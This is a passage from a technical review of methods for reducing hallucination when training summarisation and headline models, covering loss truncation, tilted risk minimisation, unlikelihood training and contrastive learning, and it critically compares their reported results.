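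Kang and Hashimoto illustrate the difference by fitting a single bell curve to data with a main cluster around zero and a smaller, noisy cluster to the right. The curve that minimises log loss has to cover both clusters, so it spreads out and peaks at about 3, where there are hardly any data. Picking only the model's most probable output would not help, because that output is unlike the data. The curve that minimises total variation distance stays close to the main cluster.

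The illustration depends on the model being too simple to fit both clusters. A large neural network could fit both, and minimising total variation distance would then mean reproducing the noise as well, because the distance is zero only when the model matches the references completely. If 35% of headlines contain unsupported facts, a perfectly faithful model is at a distance of at least 0.35 from the references, since the judge can recognise human headlines by their extra facts. Total variation distance limits the penalty for ignoring noise, but choosing which examples to ignore requires a separate rule.

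Like the reversed KL divergence that Huszár preferred, the distance is hard to minimise directly. Adversarial training is again one way round this, but text from the adversarial model that Kang and Hashimoto tested was very easy to tell from human writing. They looked for a way to reduce the distance while still training with log loss.

### The bound and its limits

A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, connects the two measures:

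$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q)^2 \le \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

If the KL divergence is 0.02, the total variation distance is at most 0.1. Minimising log loss therefore also limits the total variation distance, provided the KL divergence can get small. For the model that never adds a birthplace, the KL divergence is infinite, so the inequality gives no information about the total variation distance.

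Kang and Hashimoto's solution is to remove a share $c$ of the reference distribution and compare the model only with the rest, $P_t$. They prove that, whichever part is removed,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q)^2 \le \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, Q) + 2c + c^2$$

In the example, removing the 30% of references with a birthplace leaves exactly what the model writes, so the KL divergence is zero. The right-hand side is then 0.6 + 0.09 = 0.69, so the distance is at most its square root, 0.83. This is far above the true value of 0.30, but much tighter than an infinite bound.

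The bound becomes useless once $c$ exceeds about 0.41, because $2c + c^2$ is then greater than 1 and total variation distance can never exceed 1. Kang and Hashimoto used $c = 0.6$ in their main experiment, which makes $2c + c^2$ equal to 1.56.

Their proof contains a stronger result than the one they state. It first shows that the distance itself is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P_t \| Q)} + c$, then squares this and replaces one factor with its largest possible value. Without that last step, the bound for the birthplace example is exactly 0.30. At $c = 0.6$, the bound could still be informative if the KL divergence were small enough, though it could never guarantee a distance below 0.6.

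In practice, even the stronger version guarantees little. The KL divergence to the remaining data cannot be computed during training, so the model is trained to minimise the log loss on those data, which is never smaller than the divergence. For headlines that the source supports, the average log loss was 20.5, and half of that is about ten times the largest possible squared distance. The true KL divergence is lower by an unknown amount, so the bound helps explain why dropping data might help but does not guarantee the quality of the trained model.

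### How loss truncation works

For a given $c$, the way to get the lowest log loss on the remaining data is to drop the examples with the highest loss. Searching for the best set would take far too long, because dropping an example changes the model and therefore every other example's loss. Kang and Hashimoto instead make the choice repeatedly during training:

1. They train the model on all the data with ordinary log loss, for 100,000 updates in the headline experiment. The losses of an untrained model say little about which references are noisy. A noisy headline can also still teach the model how headlines sound.
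2. They then keep a record of the losses on the last 10,000 examples and find the threshold that separates the highest share $c$ from the rest. The program recalculates this threshold after every 10,000 examples.
3. For another 100,000 updates, the program computes the loss of each example as usual but sets it to zero if it is above the threshold. That example then has no effect on the weights. An ignored example can return later if its loss falls below the threshold.

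Suppose the recorded losses are 8, 12, 15, 18, 22, 25, 28, 31, 36 and 44. With $c = 0.6$, the model learns only from examples with losses about as low as the first four.

The value 0.6 is the share dropped, not the share kept, although dropping 60% of the training data seems extreme. The paper's algorithm defines $c$ as the fraction to drop, and the parameter in Kang and Hashimoto's code, *loss_dropper*, is called "dropc". The experiment therefore ignored about 60% of the headlines in the second half of training. Only 35% of the hand-classified sample was noisy, so even if every noisy headline had a higher loss than every clean one, more than 40% of the ignored headlines would have been clean.

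At this setting, the method removes noise but also trains the model on the most predictable headlines. Kang and Hashimoto acknowledge that it favours titles that are easy to predict and probably accurate. An unusual but accurate headline is likely to be ignored along with the invented ones. The method can also remove a whole kind of text. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) reports that loss truncation made generated stories about a quarter shorter because it had dropped long examples.

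Kang and Hashimoto varied $c$ only in tests with automatic scores. ROUGE-L for headlines was 23.2 when they dropped 60% of the data, 24.9 at 80% and 24.3 at 90%. In a second task, writing restaurant descriptions from lists of attributes, BLEU rose from 0.64 with log loss to 0.69 when they dropped half the data and 0.72 when they dropped 90%. A model trained on predictable text should match references more often, so these scores could rise without any reduction in hallucination. They did not compare factual accuracy at different values of $c$, which would have shown whether most of the benefit comes from dropping the first third of the data.

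### Quality and diversity

The main evaluation used HUSE, a score from *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019). It estimates how well the ideal judge could tell the model's headlines from human ones, using two numbers per headline: the model's probability for it, adjusted for length, and crowd workers' average rating of how typical it is. A simple classifier predicts whether a person or the model wrote each headline from the 16 headlines with the most similar numbers. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so 1 means the two sources are indistinguishable and 0 means they can always be told apart.

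Without the model's probability, the score measures quality, because it depends only on what human raters can notice. The difference between the two scores measures diversity. A system that repeatedly produces a few excellent headlines would score high on quality and low on diversity.

Kang and Hashimoto had nine workers rate each generated headline, and used 312 articles. They also tested a form of rejection sampling, in which the system samples many headlines for an article and picks one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. The last row of the table comes from the earlier study by Hashimoto and colleagues:

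| Training and decoding | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, ordinary sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Loss truncation, ordinary sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Log loss, beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Loss truncation, rejection sampling | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Log loss, sampling at temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |

With ordinary sampling, loss truncation improved quality from 0.58 to 0.70 but lost some diversity, so the overall score rose only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.58. This is a fair comparison of the two losses because the decoding is the same, although the second half of truncated training started with a learning rate a tenth of the baseline's initial rate.

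The last row makes the 0.92 for rejection sampling less impressive, because a log loss model had already reached the same quality with more diversity just by sampling at a temperature of 0.7. This temperature makes probable tokens more probable. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. The studies used different numbers of headlines and raters, but both measured a quality of 0.58 for ordinary sampling from a log loss model, so a rough comparison seems reasonable.

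None of these scores measures hallucination. The workers rated how typical a headline was, and a headline can be typical and still wrong. For example, the log loss model wrote "earthquake kills ## in southern africa" (the dataset replaces digits with #) for an article about floods. Kang and Hashimoto contrast this with a sample from the truncated model, "at least ## people killed ##,### evacuated in floods in southern african region". This names the right disaster, but the source says that people were made homeless, not that they were evacuated.

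### More factual than human headlines

For factual accuracy, Kang and Hashimoto ran a separate survey. Two workers per headline judged how much of its information was in the article, from all of it to none. The mean scores were:

| Headlines | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|
| Loss truncation, rejection sampling | 3.79 |
| Written by people | 3.63 |
| Log loss, beam search | 3.51 |
| Log loss, ordinary sampling | 2.96 |

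The standard errors were 0.05 or 0.06, so the lead over beam search is well beyond chance. The lead over human headlines is borderline, and Kang and Hashimoto say only that their method matches human headlines. Those headlines are also easy to match on this dataset, since about a third contain facts that the source lacks.

Some of the gain may come from leaving information out. In one of the paper's examples, the source text reports that the investment fund Fidelity has raised its stake in Puma to just over 5%. The human-written headline includes the 5% but calls Fidelity a private equity firm, which the source does not. The system selected "Fidelity increases stake in Puma", which is accurate but omits the 5%, so it has fewer details that could be wrong.

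The larger problem is that the best system differs from the baselines in both its loss and its decoding. Nobody rated the factual accuracy of a log loss model with rejection sampling, or of a truncated model with beam search or ordinary sampling. Decoding clearly matters a lot, since switching the log loss model from ordinary sampling to beam search raised its score by 0.55, about twice the 0.28 by which the full method beat beam search. Rejection sampling also favours probable headlines, so it could account for some or all of that 0.28.

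The appendices combine loss truncation with other decoding methods but report only ROUGE-L, so they do not supply the missing control. The log loss model scored 41.4 with beam search, while the best truncated model scored 40.9 with a sampling method that considers only the most probable tokens. The difference was thus small and slightly in favour of log loss when both models had to write highly probable headlines. Loss truncation may mainly help when the system samples freely, by removing improbable outputs that beam search would have avoided anyway.

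### Copying more from the source

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) came closer to a controlled test. They fine-tuned BART on Gigaword with and without loss truncation and had three annotators judge whether each of 200 headlines was faithful. The share of "faithful" votes rose from 83.3% to 87.2%. Even if all 600 votes per system count as independent, the sampling error on this difference is about four points either way, so the improvement could be due to chance. On a dataset of instructions from the website WikiHow, the improvement was under one point (86.9% to 87.8%).

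They also asked whether loss truncation just made the model copy more, since copying is an easy way to be faithful. The share of a headline's words that came from the source rose from 76.1% to 79.6%. As controls, they divided the training data into four groups by how much the references copied, and trained an ordinary model on each group. These models show how faithful a model can become just by training on references that copy more. On both datasets, loss truncation was no more faithful than the controls at the same level of copying.

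Extra copying seems to explain little of loss truncation's gain in faithfulness on Gigaword, although Ladhak and colleagues conclude that recent gains came mainly from more copying. A straight line between their two nearest control models gives a faithfulness of 87.1% at the baseline's level of copying and 87.8% at loss truncation's. By that estimate, the extra copying accounts for less than one point of the 3.8-point gain. The baseline was well below the line, and loss truncation brought the model almost up to it.

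The controls probably did well because a reference that shares most of its words with the source is less likely to contain an invented fact, so the controls trained on the more extractive groups also avoided many noisy references. If so, choosing references by word overlap worked about as well as choosing them by loss, and word overlap is much simpler to compute.

Other results are mixed. *Don't Take It Literally* (2021) found that loss truncation sometimes helped slightly with clean or moderately noisy data but worked poorly with heavy noise. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) made summaries more factual by dropping individual tokens from the training loss.

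### Checking references against the source

Matsumaru and colleagues checked directly whether the source supports each reference, which loss truncation does not do. They trained an entailment classifier on their human judgements, and it was right 91.7% of the time on pairs it had not seen. They used it to remove 29% of the Gigaword training pairs, about half the share that Kang and Hashimoto's experiment ignored. They then trained a model on the remaining pairs, used it to generate new headlines for the removed articles, and added these to keep the training set at its original size.

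A human judge rated 77% of the ordinary model's headlines truthful, and 85% of those from the model trained on the new data. ROUGE-1 was practically unchanged (35.80 and 35.85). One article was about suspected militants who had killed five men. The killings took place in Egypt, but the ordinary model's headline placed them in Kashmir, while the new model's headline gave no location.

The eight-point difference is also within the sampling error, since one judge rated 109 headlines per system. The share of 10,000 headlines that the classifier accepted rose from 85.8% to 93.6%, but this evidence is partly circular because the same classifier had chosen the training data.

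The classifier needed human labels and a pretrained model, whereas loss truncation uses only the losses that training already computes, which makes it easy to apply to a new task. But the classifier can keep a surprising headline if the source supports it, and can reject a predictable one that adds a weekday missing from the source.

### Tilting the average

Loss truncation either counts an example fully or ignores it. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, change the weights gradually. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over $N$ examples. Tilted risk minimisation replaces this average with

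$$\tilde{R}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t f_i}\right)$$

where $f_i$ is the loss of example $i$ and $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. A large positive tilt makes it approach the highest loss, and a large negative tilt makes it approach the lowest. For losses of 1, 1 and 10, the average is 4. The tilted loss is about 1.4 at $t = -1$ and 8.9 at $t = 1$.

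The effect on training is easiest to see from the weight that each example gets when the program updates the model:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{t f_i}}{\sum_j e^{t f_j}}$$

In ordinary training, each of the three examples has a weight of one third. At $t = -1$, the two with low loss share almost all the weight, and the third is almost ignored, with 0.006%. At $t = -0.1$, the third still has 17%. The tilt has to be negative for noisy references. A positive tilt gives more weight to the examples that the model handles worst, which can be useful when a model works badly for a minority group.

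Li, Beirami and colleagues tested negative tilts on data they had corrupted themselves. One task was to predict the biological activity of chemical compounds. When 40% of the training targets were random, the typical error was 2.83 with the ordinary average loss and 1.10 with a tilt of −2. A model trained only on the clean examples got 1.07, so tilting removed nearly all the error that the random targets had added. With 80% random targets, the error was 4.74 with the ordinary average, 1.68 with tilting and 1.04 with only the clean examples.

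The benefit was smaller in image classification. With 40% noise, tilting raised accuracy from 71.9% to 76.8%, compared with 82.0% for training on the clean images alone. With 20% noise, another method designed for wrong labels did slightly better than tilting (80.5% versus 79.5%).

Nobody appears to have tested tilted risk minimisation on hallucination, even though Ji and colleagues' survey cites it as a remedy. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021), a longer follow-up, notes that the method is not widely used in machine learning.

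Applying it to text would at least require a different tilt, because the losses of whole headlines are large and vary widely. At $t = -2$, a headline with the average noisy loss of 34.3 would get about a trillionth of the weight of one with the average clean loss of 20.5. The weights of clean headlines would also vary so much that a few very predictable headlines would dominate training. A tilt of −0.05 seems a more sensible starting point, since it would give the average noisy headline half the weight of the average clean one. Shen and colleagues had to flatten sentence probabilities in minimum risk training for the same reason.

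The noise in Li, Beirami and colleagues' data also differs from the noise in headlines. They stress that theirs was random and unstructured, which lets a method recover the real pattern even when most of the data are wrong. Unsupported facts in headlines follow patterns, because journalists add weekdays and places in conventional positions. A model can learn to expect them, much as Raunak and colleagues' models learned repeated wrong translations.

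## 2020 to 2022: penalising content the source does not support

Loss truncation stops a model from learning from suspicious references, but it adds no penalty when the model writes something the source does not support. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups added such a penalty to log loss. Some compared the output with the source, while others collected examples of false text and trained the model to avoid them. Both approaches can look better than they are, because a model trained against one kind of error may still make other kinds, and a model can avoid most errors just by copying the source.

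### Matching the words of a table

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints*, trained a Transformer to write short biographies from tables of facts. Their dataset, Wikiperson, has about 250,000 training pairs. The loss has three terms:

$$L = -\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \lVert v_{\text{table}} - v_{\text{text}} \rVert^2 + \gamma L_{\text{OT}}$$

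The first term is log loss. The second grows with the distance between $v_{\text{table}}$ and $v_{\text{text}}$, the averages of the vectors that represent the table's tokens and the text's tokens. The text here is the reference, so this term does not directly penalise unsupported content that the model generates. When the reference is noisy, the term even pulls the two averages together for a table and a text that do not match.

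The third term does look at the model's own output. It uses optimal transport, a way of measuring how much it costs to turn one distribution into another, to compare the nouns in the table with the nouns in the generated text. Each side has a total weight of 1, shared equally among its nouns, and the calculation finds the cheapest way to move the weight from one side to the other:

$$L_{\text{OT}} = \min_{U} \sum_{i,j} U_{ij}\, d(a_i, b_j)$$

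$U_{ij}$ is the weight moved from table noun $a_i$ to text noun $b_j$. The distance $d$ between two words is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so it is zero for identical words and larger for less related ones.

Suppose the table's nouns are "London" and "physicist" and the text's are "London" and "scientist". If "physicist" and "scientist" are 0.2 apart, the optimal transport distance is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.10. Suppose the model then adds an invented "knighthood", which is 0.9 from "London" and 0.7 from "physicist". Each text noun now has a weight of one third, so "knighthood" receives the leftover sixth from each table noun, and the transport distance rises to 0.067 + 0.150 + 0.117 ≈ 0.33. Leaving out the profession also increases it. If "physicist" and "London" are 0.9 apart, a text whose only noun is "London" has a transport distance of 0.45. Optimal transport therefore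 penalises both additions and omissions, whereas source reconstruction mostly penalises omissions.

Picking a single word blocks the training signal, as in Niu and colleagues' work, so Wang and colleagues replace each word with a mixture weighted by the model's probabilities. They switch this term on only after about 20,000 training steps.

The calculation ignores how the nouns relate to one another. One table in the paper lists Raleigh as the football player Willie Burden's birthplace and Atlanta as his place of death. A text that swapped the two cities would have the same transport loss as a correct one. Numbers are not nouns, so an invented year does not increase the loss either. In the paper's main example, the table lists the physicist William Ayrton as a Fellow of the Royal Society with no date, but the full model wrote that he was elected in 1901. Word vectors also tend to place two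 cities or two professions close together, so the wrong city probably increases the loss much less than an unrelated word would.

### How much the matching losses added

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness with PARENT-T, a score of their own. It combines how much of the text's wording occurs in the table with how much of the table's content occurs in the text. They added the parts of their system step by step:

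| System | PARENT-T | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 49.89 | 24.49 |
| With a copy mechanism | 54.29 | 24.57 |
| With copying and smaller word vectors | 54.36 | 25.07 |
| The same, with the averaged-vector loss | 55.30 | 23.86 |
| The same, with the transport loss instead | 55.80 | 25.29 |
| With both losses | 56.10 | 24.56 |

The copy mechanism, which lets the decoder take a word straight from the table, added 4.4 points, while the two new losses together added 1.7. PARENT-T also rewards much the same thing as the transport loss, the use of the table's words, so a higher score does not show that the model got the relations between those words right.

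Human raters extracted the entities from 100 descriptions per system. In the full model's descriptions, 79.8% of the entities appeared in the table, compared with 76.6% for the best older system. The older systems were all recurrent networks, and the raters did not assess a Transformer with copying but without the new losses. The ratings therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from the losses rather than the better network.

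Copying from the source is more of a problem in dialogue and summarisation than in generating biographies from tables, because a biography should copy names and dates from its table.

### Making chosen tokens less likely

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, took a more direct approach. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty that lowers the probability of every token on a list of negative candidates, $C_t$:

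$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_t \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\left(1 - P(c \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The penalty is 2.30 if the model gives an unwanted token a probability of 0.9, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. It grows without limit as the probability approaches 1, so it acts most strongly against the errors to which the model assigns the highest probability.

The method was originally designed to reduce repetition, not hallucination. For example, a language model listing the languages in a song repeated "Portuguese" dozens of times. Negative candidates for this problem are readily available. Welleck and colleagues used tokens that had already appeared in the text and, in a later stage, tokens from repeated phrases in the model's own continuations. With greedy decoding, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44.2% to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human text. Crowd workers preferred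 the new model to the baseline 82% of the time when both used beam search.

Reducing repetition does not necessarily make generated text more accurate. In one continuation about a basketball player, the baseline repeated the same college honour with different dates. The retrained model instead generated an honour for professionals and, a month later, a place among the finalists for a college award.

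The penalty also does not specify what the model should write instead. Welleck and colleagues' analysis of the gradient shows that, when the two losses have equal weight and the unwanted token has a probability above 0.5, training raises the scores of all other tokens, not only the correct one. If a model wrongly gives "Thursday" a high probability in a headline, penalising it could shift some of that probability to "Friday".

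### Contradictions in dialogue

Using this penalty against false statements requires examples of them. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, found them in Dialogue NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from casual conversations. The pairs are labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They trained a chat model with log loss on the consistent and neutral pairs, and applied the unlikelihood penalty to every token of the second sentence in 110,000 contradictory pairs.

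When the ordinary model scored a neutral sentence and a contradictory one, it gave the neutral one the higher probability per token in only 18% of cases, which is worse than chance. A likely reason is that contradictions often repeat most of the earlier wording. In one pair, a speaker mentions working in real estate for 12 years. The ordinary model gave a near-copy that said "fifteen years" a slightly higher probability per token than a correct paraphrase.

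Unlikelihood training raised the share from 18% to 78%. When the alternative followed from the earlier sentence, the share rose from 72% to 96%. With a whole conversation as context, the model rated the neutral sentence more likely 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary conversation.

These are large gains, but the test contradictions came from the same dataset as the training ones, and the model only scored sentences written by others. Li, Roller and colleagues had people evaluate the model's own text, but only for repetition and vocabulary, so it is not known whether the model contradicted itself less in conversation.

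I would expect a further problem in carrying this recipe over to summaries.

A neutral sentence adds something that the earlier text neither supports nor rules out. This is normal in casual conversation, and the training treats it as good. In a summary, such a sentence is an extrinsic hallucination, so a summariser trained on these labels would learn to avoid contradictions but not unsupported additions.

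### False summaries as training examples

In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) built false examples specifically for summarisation. They first had annotators mark the errors in 600 summaries by BART and PEGASUS, another pretrained model. On XSum, 58.7% of BART's summaries contained something that neither the article nor Wikipedia confirmed. The models tended to give a low probability to the first token of such errors. In one football summary, BART gave a probability of 0.10 to the first token of "Manchester City", an invented opponent, but 0.92 to "Wayne", the correct first name of the player Rooney, which was also missing from the source.

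They then made false summaries in four ways. The examples below all start from a reference about a rare owl found emaciated in Flintshire:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Swap a name for another of the same type from the article | The owl was found in Bettisfield |
| Blank out a name and have BART fill the gap without the article | It was found in a field in South Yorkshire |
| Cut the reference off before a name and have a summariser finish it | It was found in Nottinghamshire and is at a wildlife centre |
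| Keep a summariser's own output if it was unsure of a name or number | A golden owl was found in a former coal mine in Lancashire |

For true examples, they used the reference and a paraphrase of it, made by translating it into German and back. The contrastive loss pulls the two true summaries together and pushes the false ones away. For true summaries $i$ and $j$, it is

$$L_{\text{CL}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i, h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i, h_k)/\tau)}$$

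The vector $h$ represents a whole summary and is the average of the decoder's final states, passed through a small extra network. The function sim is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is 1, and $k$ runs over the other true summary and all the false ones. If the two true summaries have a similarity of 0.9 and each of five false ones has a similarity of 0.8 to the first true one, the loss is 1.71. If training lowers those five similarities to zero, the loss falls to 1.11.

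This loss changes the model's internal representation of summaries and, unlike the unlikelihood penalty, contains no token probabilities, so any effect on what the model writes is indirect. Cao and Wang add it to log loss with equal weight.

The true examples are a weak point. Most XSum references contain unsupported content themselves, so the loss often contrasts one unsupported summary with another.

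### Results on XSum and CNN/DM

The main automatic measure was QuestEval, a question-answering metric that also checks the summary against questions written from the article. On XSum, its correlation with the share of wrong words was −0.43. The scores were:

| Training | BART, XSum | BART, CNN/DM | PEGASUS, XSum | PEGASUS, CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 33.09 | 50.94 | 32.50 | 50.21 |
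| Contrastive, with unsure outputs as false summaries | 33.35 | 51.05 | 33.21 | 50.85 |
| Contrastive, with summaries of other articles | 33.18 | 50.99 | 32.64 | 51.03 |
| Unlikelihood, with unsure outputs as false summaries | 32.01 | 50.82 | 31.66 | 50.92 |

All the gains are below one point. The third row is a useful control because a summary of a different article is obviously wrong and contains no subtle error to learn from. On CNN/DM, these mismatched summaries worked about as well as the carefully made false ones, which had a clear advantage only on XSum.

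Unlikelihood training on the same false summaries gave worse XSum scores than log loss alone. This may be because it penalises every token of a false summary, even though most of those tokens are correct. Across all the kinds of false summary that Cao and Wang tried, contrastive training scored higher than unlikelihood training in 23 of 28 comparisons.

Three annotators also compared summaries of 100 articles per dataset with those of the log loss model. These are the shares they judged more and less factual:

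| Method | XSum, more / less factual | CNN/DM, more / less factual |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, with unsure outputs | 31.3% / 7.0% | 20.0% / 2.3% |
| Contrastive, with summaries of other articles | 21.7% / 10.3% | 20.7% / 2.3% |
| Unlikelihood, with gaps filled by BART | 26.3% / 11.7% | 17.3% / 3.0% |
| Log loss, choosing the output with an entailment model | 23.7% / 4.7% | 4.7% / 0.7% |

By both human ratings and QuestEval, the constructed errors helped on XSum and made no difference on CNN/DM. But the annotators saw the log loss summary with its errors already highlighted, which makes a corrected error easy to notice and a new one easier to miss, so the ratings may overstate the lead over log loss. The comparison between the four methods is fairer because the highlighting was the same for all four.

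In Cao and Wang's human evaluation on XSum, annotators rated the best contrastive model more informative than log loss in 8.7% of cases and less informative in 13.0%, although the paper describes the contrastive summaries as more informative too.

### Errors unlike the constructed ones

Two later groups retrained CLIFF and tested it more widely. Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, trained each model three times. On XSum, CLIFF still improved QuestEval scores, by 0.33 points for PEGASUS and 0.38 for BART. On CNN/DM, the gains were only 0.01 and 0.08. Removing noisy examples from the training data improved PEGASUS more than CLIFF did on both datasets, by 0.55 and 0.42 points.

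Song and colleagues also tested a kind of error that CLIFF's false summaries do not target, in which a model writes facts it learned in pretraining instead of those in the article. They replaced a name throughout an article and its reference with another name, such as one actor's with another's, and checked whether the model used the new name. With log loss, PEGASUS gave the correct name's first token a probability 0.734 lower on the altered XSum articles than on the originals. The drop was nearly the same with CLIFF, at 0.727, and was 0.681 with data filtering.

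When they added altered articles to the training data, the drop shrank to 0.132. The same procedure produced both the training examples and the test, as with Agarwal and colleagues' perturbed translations.

*FactPEGASUS* (Wan and Bansal, 2022) applied CLIFF to a smaller version of BART and used a trained classifier to estimate the share of sentences with an error. This share fell from 60.7% to 53.1% on XSum and from 19.7% to 18.5% on Gigaword, but rose from 45.8% to 57.4% on the WikiHow instructions, even though ROUGE-L improved there. CLIFF may have failed on WikiHow because instructions contain few named entities, and most of CLIFF's false summaries start from a named entity.

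In Wan and Bansal's human evaluation on XSum, annotators judged CLIFF's summaries factual 29.3% of the time, compared with 24.7% for ordinary BART. With 100 articles and three judgements each, this 4.6-point difference has a sampling error of about seven points either way, so it could be due to chance.

Their own system also included a contrastive loss, which compares each summary with the article instead of with other summaries, and a corrector that replaced or deleted names in the references if the article did not contain them. On XSum, the better version of the contrastive loss lowered the estimated sentence error from 59.3% to 57.6%. The corrector lowered it to 39.0%, and adding the contrastive loss made no further difference. On Gigaword, where the references are cleaner, the two methods lowered the error by similar amounts, 1.4 and 1.9 points.

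Stopping training on unsupported names was much more effective than training against invented ones, at least on XSum. However, when the corrector deletes names, it can leave ungrammatical references, such as a sentence about an Olympic cyclist that begins with "Won her second Olympic silver".

### More faithful, or just copying more

Copying complicates all of these results. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors become more frequent as a model's summary sentences move further from the source's wording. Ladhak and colleagues measured how strong the effect is with their control models, which differ only in how much the training references copy. For Gigaword headlines the results were:

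| References used in training | Headline words found in the source | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Copy least | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Copy most | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Choosing references with more copied words therefore raised faithfulness by 17 points without a modified training loss. On WikiHow the difference was 23 points, although the share of copied words rose only from 81.3% to 90.2%. Automatic measures of faithfulness also rise with copying, so a gain of a few points on any of them could come from copying alone.

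None of these studies compared content matching, unlikelihood training or CLIFF with control models that copy the same amount. Ladhak and colleagues tested other methods, and Wan and Bansal reused the Gigaword controls but did not include CLIFF. The only evidence is indirect and comes from Cao and Wang's annotators, who recorded how each model had corrected the log loss model's errors. The contrastive models replaced a wrong detail with a right one more often than unlikelihood training did, though sometimes they left the detail out. For an article about the supermarket chain Tesco selling its American stores, the log loss model's summary included an invented price of about 150 million, while the contrastive model's summary named the buyer and gave no price.

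Correcting a wrong name usually increases copying, because the right name is normally in the article. The amount of copying alone therefore cannot show whether a model has understood the source better or is just reusing more of its sentences.

Unlikelihood training can also push a model away from its source. In a dialogue task where the model answers using a Wikipedia passage, Li, Roller and colleagues found that an ordinary model took 44.1% of its word sequences from the context, while people took 16.0%. Penalising copied sequences reduced the model's share to 22.9%. They regarded this as an improvement but did not check whether the replies still agreed with the passage. Ladhak and colleagues' results suggest that some replies no longer agreed with it.

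Summaries can copy less without becoming less faithful. For each Gigaword article, Ladhak and colleagues took the outputs of the four control models and picked the least copied headline that human judges had called faithful. These headlines scored 98.0% for faithfulness with 63.6% of their words from the source, while the ordinary model scored 83.3% with 76.1%. The 98.0% is optimistic because the same judgements were used to choose the headlines and to score them. With a trained classifier in place of the judges, the score was 84.2% with 64.6% of words copied, which is about as faithful as the ordinary model with much less copying. Wan and Bansal's full system was also more faithful than the controls at the same level of copying, but it combined the corrector and the contrastive loss with a new form of pretraining.

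## 2022 to 2024: loss truncation re-examined

Loss truncation assumes that the highest-loss references are mostly noisy. Kang and Hashimoto had checked this on 300 headlines from one dataset. Later groups tested it on other kinds of text and tried dropping individual tokens instead of whole references. The assumption holds fairly well on some datasets and hardly at all on others.

### Copying comes early, invention later

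Goyal, Xu and colleagues, in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, saved copies of BART and PEGASUS at ten points during fine-tuning and had each copy summarise the same 800 articles. On XSum, factual errors became more common as training went on, although the researchers had expected them to become rarer. After 10% of training, BART already paraphrased about as freely as the references do. Over the rest of training, its ROUGE-1 score rose from 41.9 to 44.7, but a trained classifier found errors in a slowly growing share of its summaries. Some of the later gain in ROUGE may therefore come from learning to invent details as the references do.

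The model also learned supported words sooner than unsupported ones. In an XSum reference about a suspect package at an office in Belfast, the model soon gave a high probability to "package", which is in the article, but took much longer to learn "Party", which the researchers marked as unsupported. This supports the idea behind loss truncation, as long as truncation starts before the model has learned the noise.

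Goyal and colleagues therefore fine-tuned BART on XSum with ordinary log loss for 5,000 steps, then applied loss truncation to individual tokens for another 5,000. In this second stage, they ignored roughly the 50% of tokens with the highest loss but still trained on the other tokens in the same reference.

One reference says that the rugby player Jack Lam, a Bristol flanker, has a new contract with his Championship club until 2018. The article gives his surname but not his first name, the league or the year. In the second half of training, the program dropped "Jack", "Championship", "until" and "2018". It also dropped "flank" but kept the ending "er", which is easy to predict after "flank". The program can keep other unsupported content in the same way whenever the first token makes the rest easy to predict.

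Token truncation made XSum summaries more factual, as measured by the classifier, without more copying. Dropping whole references was no better than ordinary training. The researchers suggest that three or four unsupported words in a twenty-word summary hardly change its average loss.

Their other experiment shows that high loss is not always a sign of noise. On CNN/DM they dropped the tokens with the *lowest* loss, to make the model copy less. In one reference summary, a footballer is described as "partially successful" against a ban, a fair paraphrase of an article about his appeal. After the first 3,000 training steps, those words were among the ones with high loss, so ordinary truncation would have removed them and kept the copied words.

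### A less favourable test on XSum

Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, compared both kinds of truncation on 3,000 XSum articles. They used the same type of classifier for whole sentences and a separate one that estimates how many of the named entities are unsupported and false:

| Training | Sentences judged factual | Entities judged false | Words not in the source | ROUGE-1 |
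|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 34.6% | 17.2% | 27.9% | 45.1 |
| Dropping 30% of references | 36.4% | 16.1% | 26.8% | 44.1 |
| Dropping 50% of references | 37.5% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 43.7 |
| Dropping 70% of references | 38.8% | 15.9% | 26.6% | 42.7 |
| Dropping 30% of tokens | 34.7% | 16.6% | 28.0% | 43.3 |
| Dropping 50% of tokens | 36.6% | 17.8% | 25.3% | 42.2 |
| Dropping 70% of tokens | 41.7% | 19.9% | 24.0% | 35.5 |
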